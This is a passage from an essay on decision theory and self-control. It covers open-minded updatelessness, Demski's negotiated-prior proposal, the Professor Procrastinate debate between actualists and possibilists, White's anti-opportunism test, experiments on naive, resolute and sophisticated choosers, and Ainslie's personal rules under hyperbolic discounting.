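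To her surprise, he dares. It now occurs to her that he may be what Macé and colleagues call a "crazy" predictor, who dares no matter what she does. (He could still be rational if, for example, he committed himself because of a principle of fairness that she had never thought of.) If Alice is *closed-minded*, she ignores this new idea, carries out her policy and crashes.

If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, had she thought of one. She then follows the policy that would have been best under that revised prior. If the probability is *p*, always daring would have been worth −10*p* and swerving if he dares would have been worth −1, so she should swerve if *p* is more than 1/10. If she thinks she should have given the two kinds of predictor equal probability, always daring would have been worth −5, so she swerves.

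Alice still isn't updating in the ordinary way. The predictor's move made her think of a new possibility, but she doesn't use it as evidence about which kind of predictor she is facing. If she decides that *p* should have been 1/20, daring was worth −0.5, so she dares. She can tell that she is about to crash, since a normal predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved, but she dares anyway. Anyone who wanted the agent to take the safe box in the bomb case will want Alice to swerve too.

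Alice's earlier self has not bound her to anything, since the earlier self planned to dare in exactly this situation and the later self drops the plan. One commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* accepts this, holding that an agent can't commit her future self to things and should just do what she would have committed herself to under a reconstructed prior. The commenter compares this to Meacham's rule. Alice still has a way of judging policies, and her earlier self can rely on her to use it even without knowing what she will conclude.

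It also means that Alice now judges her policy from a viewpoint nobody ever held. Her earlier self had never thought of crazy predictors, so her later self decides what that self should have believed. She does this when she would very much like to swerve, and she could easily persuade herself that 1/10 had always been too low.

A rule for revising priors would limit this temptation. One candidate is *reverse Bayesianism*, under which the agent must keep the relative probabilities of the possibilities she had already thought of. But this rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, which is what Alice needs to know. Critics also object that thinking of something new can itself be evidence about the old possibilities. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set her prior.

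An opponent can exploit an open-minded agent. If a normal predictor foresees that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, he can make her think of them by daring. She then gets −1, while a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that in some problems no policy can both be best by the revised prior and avoid such exploitation. They prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior.

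Kokotajlo objected that the race would start again, with agents now competing to influence which possibilities the others think of. Someone could threaten an open-minded agent, expecting her to revise her prior when she learned of the threat and then give in. The defence was that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, since she would have wanted to swerve then too. Kokotajlo replied, fairly, that someone who gives in to ordinary threats could say much the same. He did think it plausible that being updateless only about observations would make the problem somewhat less severe.

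Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) offers a more definite way to replace a bad prior. In its example, a machine doesn't know whether people love puppies or rainbows and starts out thinking each equally likely. A world full of puppies is worth 90 to puppy lovers, and a world full of rainbows is worth 100 to rainbow lovers. If people care only about their own world, the machine's best policy is to find out what they love and make that, which is worth 95 on average. But if they care just as much about what the machine would have made in the other possible world, making rainbows in both worlds is worth ½ × 200 = 100, while finding out is still worth 95. Under UDT, the machine therefore makes rainbows even for puppy lovers, though it could learn within seconds what they love.

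Demski would have the machine treat the two hypotheses as if they were negotiating. If they reach no agreement, the machine does what an agent who updates would do. It may depart from this only if neither hypothesis comes out worse, and among the policies that meet this condition, it chooses the one with the largest product of gains. Making rainbows everywhere would be worth nothing if people love puppies, so the machine can't do that. The result is the same as following UDT with a prior chosen for fairness instead of the one the machine actually held at the start.

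A commenter thought that rainbows were the right answer, given what the example assumes about people's values. Demski replied that his method does better by people's true values, whatever they turn out to be. But by his own numbers, it does worse if people love rainbows, because making rainbows everywhere is then worth 200 and the negotiated policy is worth only 100. His method guarantees that people do at least as well as they would with a machine that updates. This protects them from being ignored altogether, but they may have to give up some expected value in return.

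An open-minded agent may still want to bind herself to her present policy. Macé and colleagues think she would do so only for at least one of three reasons:

- It takes too much computation to keep revising her prior.
- Other agents respond better to a fixed policy, perhaps because it is easier to predict.
- She expects to acquire beliefs or preferences that she does not now endorse.

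## Later selves that may fail, and what people do

The last of these reasons applies to anyone who expects to go wrong later by her present standards. Most of the theories discussed so far assume that she won't. Demski and colleagues' chess player is certain that she will follow her rule, and Meacham considers only agents who almost always follow a rule when asking whether it recommends itself. But most people have broken many resolutions, so they need to know how to plan for a later self who could follow the best policy, and would be right to, but probably won't.

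### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers discuss this problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith introduced the case in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a well-known version in 1986, which Baker retells in *Knowing Yourself—and Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process*. A friend who thinks clearly but writes murkily asks Procrastinate to review his new book. Procrastinate's review would bring out merits that other reviewers would miss. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and no review will appear, which is the worst outcome. Nothing compels him to put it off, and he knows all this when he is asked.

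*Actualists* think he should decline. They treat what he would in fact do after accepting as part of his situation, and given that, declining leads to a better result. *Possibilists* think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him and he is free to complete it. Sophisticated choosers, such as Strotz's consistent planner, are actualists about their own plans.

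Both possibilism and actualism can give verdicts that look absurd. In a harsher version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Procrastinate is asked to comment on a student's paper. If he agrees and then does nothing, the student will get no job offers and commit suicide. Under possibilism, he should still agree. Baker argues against actualism with the case of Sarah, who is in the control room of a power plant that is about to explode. She can save everyone by briefly holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it, and she would let go and run even though she is able to hold on. If she presses an alarm button instead, half of her co-workers will survive. Under actualism, she should press the button, and she could defend the other deaths by saying that she would otherwise have let everyone die.

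Possibilists reply that what Procrastinate should do differs from what he should do *given that he won't write the review*. A friend who knows him well should advise him to decline, but Fred Feldman denied that this makes declining the right choice. If a child always does the opposite of what we tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, although he ought to.

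This reply is less convincing when only the agent's own interests are at stake. Christopher Woodard imagines a woman who is afraid of flying. She would do best to buy a plane ticket and board, but if she buys the ticket, she won't board. It is hard to believe that she should buy it. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, insists that cases like hers are no different from the moral ones, because boarding is still under her control.

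The actualists Jackson and Pargetter thought that Procrastinate should decline, but also that he should accept and write the review. He can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation of how he can still do everything he ought to. His reason to decline is that he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he accepted and wrote it, he would no longer have that reason.

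Baker thinks that the objections to both views succeed, because ordinary moral thinking contains three principles that conflict here: a foreseeable lapse can be a decisive reason to avoid a situation, acting on a decisive reason is justified, and a wrong act is not justified by the fact that one would otherwise freely do something worse. The dispute matters less to someone making a plan than it seems. If Procrastinate is sure that he won't write, a possibilist can also advise him to decline, given that he won't. The two sides then disagree mainly about whether he does wrong by declining.

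### The alcoholic and the bar

Meacham's rule, under which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do, is possibilist about later selves, which is why the alcoholic in his example should go to the bar under the rule. Suppose a sober evening there is worth 10 to her, an evening at home is worth 0, and an evening of drinking is worth −100. If she thinks she has an even chance of drinking, the expected value of going is ½ × 10 − ½ × 100 = −45. She should go only if the chance that she will drink is less than 1 in 11. But Meacham's rule compares strategies on the supposition that she follows them, so "go and don't drink" scores 10 however unlikely she is to stay sober.

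As Meacham points out, under EDT she should stay at home, because the value of going to the bar depends on what she expects to do there. She could make the trip sensible by binding herself, perhaps by taking a friend who will drag her home. If she has no such friend, the advice she gets from Meacham's rule suits a woman who does. She can object, as Meacham did to Arntzenius and colleagues, that this answers a different problem from the one she faces.

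The two versions of updateless decision theory differ in a similar way. Under UDT 1.1, she assumes that she will follow the policy she picks, so she goes to the bar. Under UDT 1.0, she takes account of what she expects to do elsewhere and stays at home. But the same reasoning led the agent with the two buttons to press red twice. An agent who treats her later conduct as given can avoid a failure that would really have happened, but she can also get stuck with a poor result that she had no need to expect. She has to know whether she is weak or merely badly coordinated. The traveller at the cash machine doesn't have this problem, because she has no later choice at which she could fail.

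### When a forecast becomes an excuse

Predicting one's own failures can also be a way of avoiding responsibility for them. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines asking a friend what he will do with a large sum of money he has just received. The friend says he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only making a prediction, speculating about his choice as though somebody else were going to make it.

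The philosopher Berislav Marušić calls this *epistemic evasion*. He objects to people using evidence to predict what they will freely do when they should be deciding what to do. White thinks this objection goes too far. Someone who expects to be cruel to her mother if she phones her on Mother's Day only admits that she can't settle the matter by deciding now, without denying that she would be responsible for what she said.

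White does accept a narrower restriction, which he takes from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. A prediction about the choice a person is now making can't be a reason for making it one way or the other. If a woman is deciding whether to get up, the fact that she will probably stay in bed is no reason for or against getting up. For the same reason, the traveller's record of broken promises matters when she decides in the desert whether to buy the device, but at the cash machine it gives her no reason to keep her money.

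People can misuse a prediction even when it is about a later choice. White contrasts Pierre with the woman who emails her mother instead of phoning. A friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he decides to reveal it now, while it will make him popular. Both choose their second-best option because they expect to fail at the best one, but the woman is trying to limit the harm her failure would do, while Pierre is taking advantage of his expected failure to gain popularity.

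White turns this into a test, which he calls an *anti-opportunism constraint*. The test compares the best course of action (A), the second-best (B), and the failure the person expects (C). A reason for preferring B to C counts only if it is not also a reason for preferring B to A. Sparing her mother's feelings is a reason to email rather than phone and be cruel, but not a reason to email rather than phone and be kind, so it counts. Popularity is a reason for Pierre to tell the secret now rather than later, but it is equally a reason to tell it rather than keep it, so it doesn't count. Wanting to cheer someone up wouldn't justify telling it now either. But he could tell it now if he expected to blurt it out later in a way that would harm his friend much more.

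By this test, the alcoholic may stay at home to avoid getting drunk. Professor Procrastinate may decline to review his friend's book so that someone else will review it, but not because he would enjoy having no deadline.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, agrees that Procrastinate should decline, but she explains what is wrong with him by starting from unproblematic cases. A woman can be certain that she will marry her partner and still have to decide to do it. She can also believe a close friend's prediction that she will adopt a child while she is still working out her reasons for adopting. Someone considering whistle-blowing may even need to predict that her resolve will hold before it makes sense to begin. In all these cases, the prediction matches what the person would choose to do and doesn't interfere with her decision.

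According to Hieronymi, what goes wrong for Procrastinate is that he has good reasons to expect one future and good reasons to choose another. She calls this disunity a defect of agency, of the ordinary kind that people call weakness of will. When all is well, a person can settle now what it would be best to do later and count on herself to do it. If she has to make a side bet to get the review written, she is planning around her later self as she would around somebody else. Hieronymi still recommends the side bet if it will work, and declining if nothing will. (She would also adjust White's test. In her view, Pierre's mistake is not that he welcomes a flaw in his character, but that he acts on the kind of reasons he already thinks would be poor ones for telling the secret later.)

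Binding can look wasteful to someone who expects it to fail. White describes Patty, who is trying to give up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes because she will probably start again and would then save about $10. Keeping the packet passes the anti-opportunism test, since it doesn't conflict with giving up for good. Yet something seems wrong with it, because throwing the packet away would help her succeed. White suggests that people should perhaps ignore or discount losses they will suffer only if they fail, when accepting those losses makes success more likely. He is unsure whether this needs a separate principle. Even a small improvement in Patty's chance of quitting may be worth more than $10, so throwing the packet away may already have the higher expected value.

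### What people do in experiments

A sophisticated chooser needs an accurate forecast of her later self, so it matters to her how people usually behave, but experimenters have had trouble finding out. A naive person and a resolute one both adopt the plan that looks best at the start, and they differ only in whether they carry it out. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to know what they planned. The economist John Hey explains that people have no incentive to announce their plan honestly unless they have to follow it, and if they have to follow it, they make no later choice for the experimenter to observe.

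In a 2009 experiment, Hey and Lotito observed how people valued decision problems as well as what they chose. Most subjects were naive or resolute, with naive slightly more common, and very few were sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione (2011), in *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?*, used a simpler design in which each subject made two decisions about how to allocate a sum of money, with a random event in between. They also allowed for *myopic* people, who don't look ahead to the second decision. They classed the majority as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and rather few as naive or myopic.

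Both experiments found many resolute people, but naive people were common in one and rare in the other. Because the designs differ so much, these shares may reflect the tasks as much as the people. Some people also have no inconsistency to deal with, so Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, include a separate type for people who maximise expected utility. Their subjects don't know the odds of the random events. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* also sorts people into resolute, naive and sophisticated types. For more than half of its subjects, it rejects the hypothesis that they update their beliefs by Bayes's rule.

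A person whom an experimenter classes as resolute may have carried out her plan without resisting anything, either because she still thought it was right, like the mother who tossed a coin for the gift, or because she didn't bother to reconsider it. These experiments also involve money and chance, and someone who sticks to an allocation of money may still give in to watching a second episode of television.

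Even perfect data about how people choose would not show which way of choosing is rational. If most people are resolute, a sophisticated chooser can say that most people make a mistake, and McClennen can say the same if most people are naive. Comparing how well each type does might help, but we would first need to decide whether to judge a resolute person by her preferences at the start or by those she has when she acts, which is exactly where the theories differ. The data can help an earlier self predict what she will do later, and so decide whether a commitment device is worth paying for.

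Some people do want such devices. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, recalls the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that poor people preferred to buy coal or alcohol in small amounts, although keeping a stock at home would have been cheaper. The economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin published the best-known field trial in 2006. A bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen current or former clients an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among all those offered the account than in a control group.

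The trial shows that a substantial minority wanted to be bound and that the offer changed how much people saved. The other 72% were not necessarily naive. Some may have been able to save without help, and others may have wanted to keep their options open, as Strotz suggested.

### Personal rules

Ainslie, a psychiatrist, thinks people can often control themselves without such devices, and he explains how by the way they discount the future. In his account, a reward that is some time away has a present value of

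value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 0.9 per day, and she can have 1.5 units of reward today or 10 units in ten days. The larger reward is now worth 10/(1 + 9) = 1, so she takes the smaller one.

Suppose instead that she will face the same choice every ten days, four times in all, and must decide all four today. The four larger rewards are worth 1 + 0.53 + 0.36 + 0.27, or about 2.15, and the four smaller ones are worth 1.5 + 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.05, or about 1.78, so she chooses to wait every time. If she discounted by the same proportion each day, as in Strotz's harmony case, she would never wait. With the first larger reward still worth 1 and the first smaller one 1.5, the four larger rewards would be worth 1.11 and the four smaller ones 1.67.

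Usually, though, she doesn't have to choose for all four occasions at once. Taking the smaller reward today and waiting on the other three would be better still, worth about 2.65. Thoma used the same kind of exception against Gauthier in the coffee break case.

Ainslie's answer is that if she gives in today, she may not believe that she will wait on the other three occasions. She has what he calls a *personal rule*, and she takes each choice as evidence of whether she will keep it. If she expects one lapse to lead to a lapse every time, giving in is worth only 1.78, so she waits. If she is sure that she will keep the rule after waiting today, she should wait unless she thinks the rule has more than about a 43% chance of surviving a lapse.

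Some experiments support this. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) had students choose on five occasions between a smaller, earlier sum of money and a larger, later one. A much larger proportion chose the later sum when they had to choose for all five occasions at once, and the same happened with pizza. Other students chose separately each time, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. They were more patient than students who heard no such suggestion, but less patient than those who chose for all five at once. In a later study by Hofmeyr and colleagues, the suggestion also made smokers more patient.

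Ainslie and John Monterosso found that rats also waited more often when they chose for three trials at once. The effect of choosing in series is therefore unlikely to depend on human culture. But rats presumably don't see their choices as precedents, so Ainslie relies on a thought experiment to isolate that part of the account. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse a cigarette today. She also has no reason to refuse if the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today. Refusing seems worth the effort only if her future smoking is still in doubt.

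A personal rule falls between binding a later self and trusting her judgement. It leaves all her options open, and she can keep it even while considering the temptation. Ainslie objects that philosophers who explain resolve as not reconsidering one's plans can't account for this. But the later self may refuse a cigarette only because of what she would lose by breaking her rule, not because she thinks that one cigarette would harm her. Her earlier self can rely on her as long as she sees today's choice as a precedent.

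A person may find a way around her own rule. An alcoholic can tell herself that drinking on New Year's Eve doesn't count, and then make the same exception for her birthday. Ainslie thinks rules work best when there is a bright line between keeping and breaking them, as there is between some smoking and none. He cites studies in which most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics recover, but only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off. Dieters have to eat something, so it is easier for them to redraw the line. If the traveller will never need another ride, and cares only about her life and her money, a personal rule gives her no reason to pay, because she has no series of similar choices ahead of her.

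CDT and EDT can also disagree about precedents. If a later self gives up because she remembers a lapse, the lapse is a cause of her giving up, and CDT can take this into account. But a choice may only be evidence of what the agent will do later. Schwarz imagines that Procrastinate has a phone call to make and would rather go on playing a computer game. Under CDT, whichever he is inclined to do, the other looks better. If he is about to call, he can expect his later self to call in the same situation, so he may as well go on playing. If he is about to go on playing, he has no reason to think that his later self will call, so he had better call now. Under EDT, he treats playing now as evidence that he won't call later either, so he calls now.
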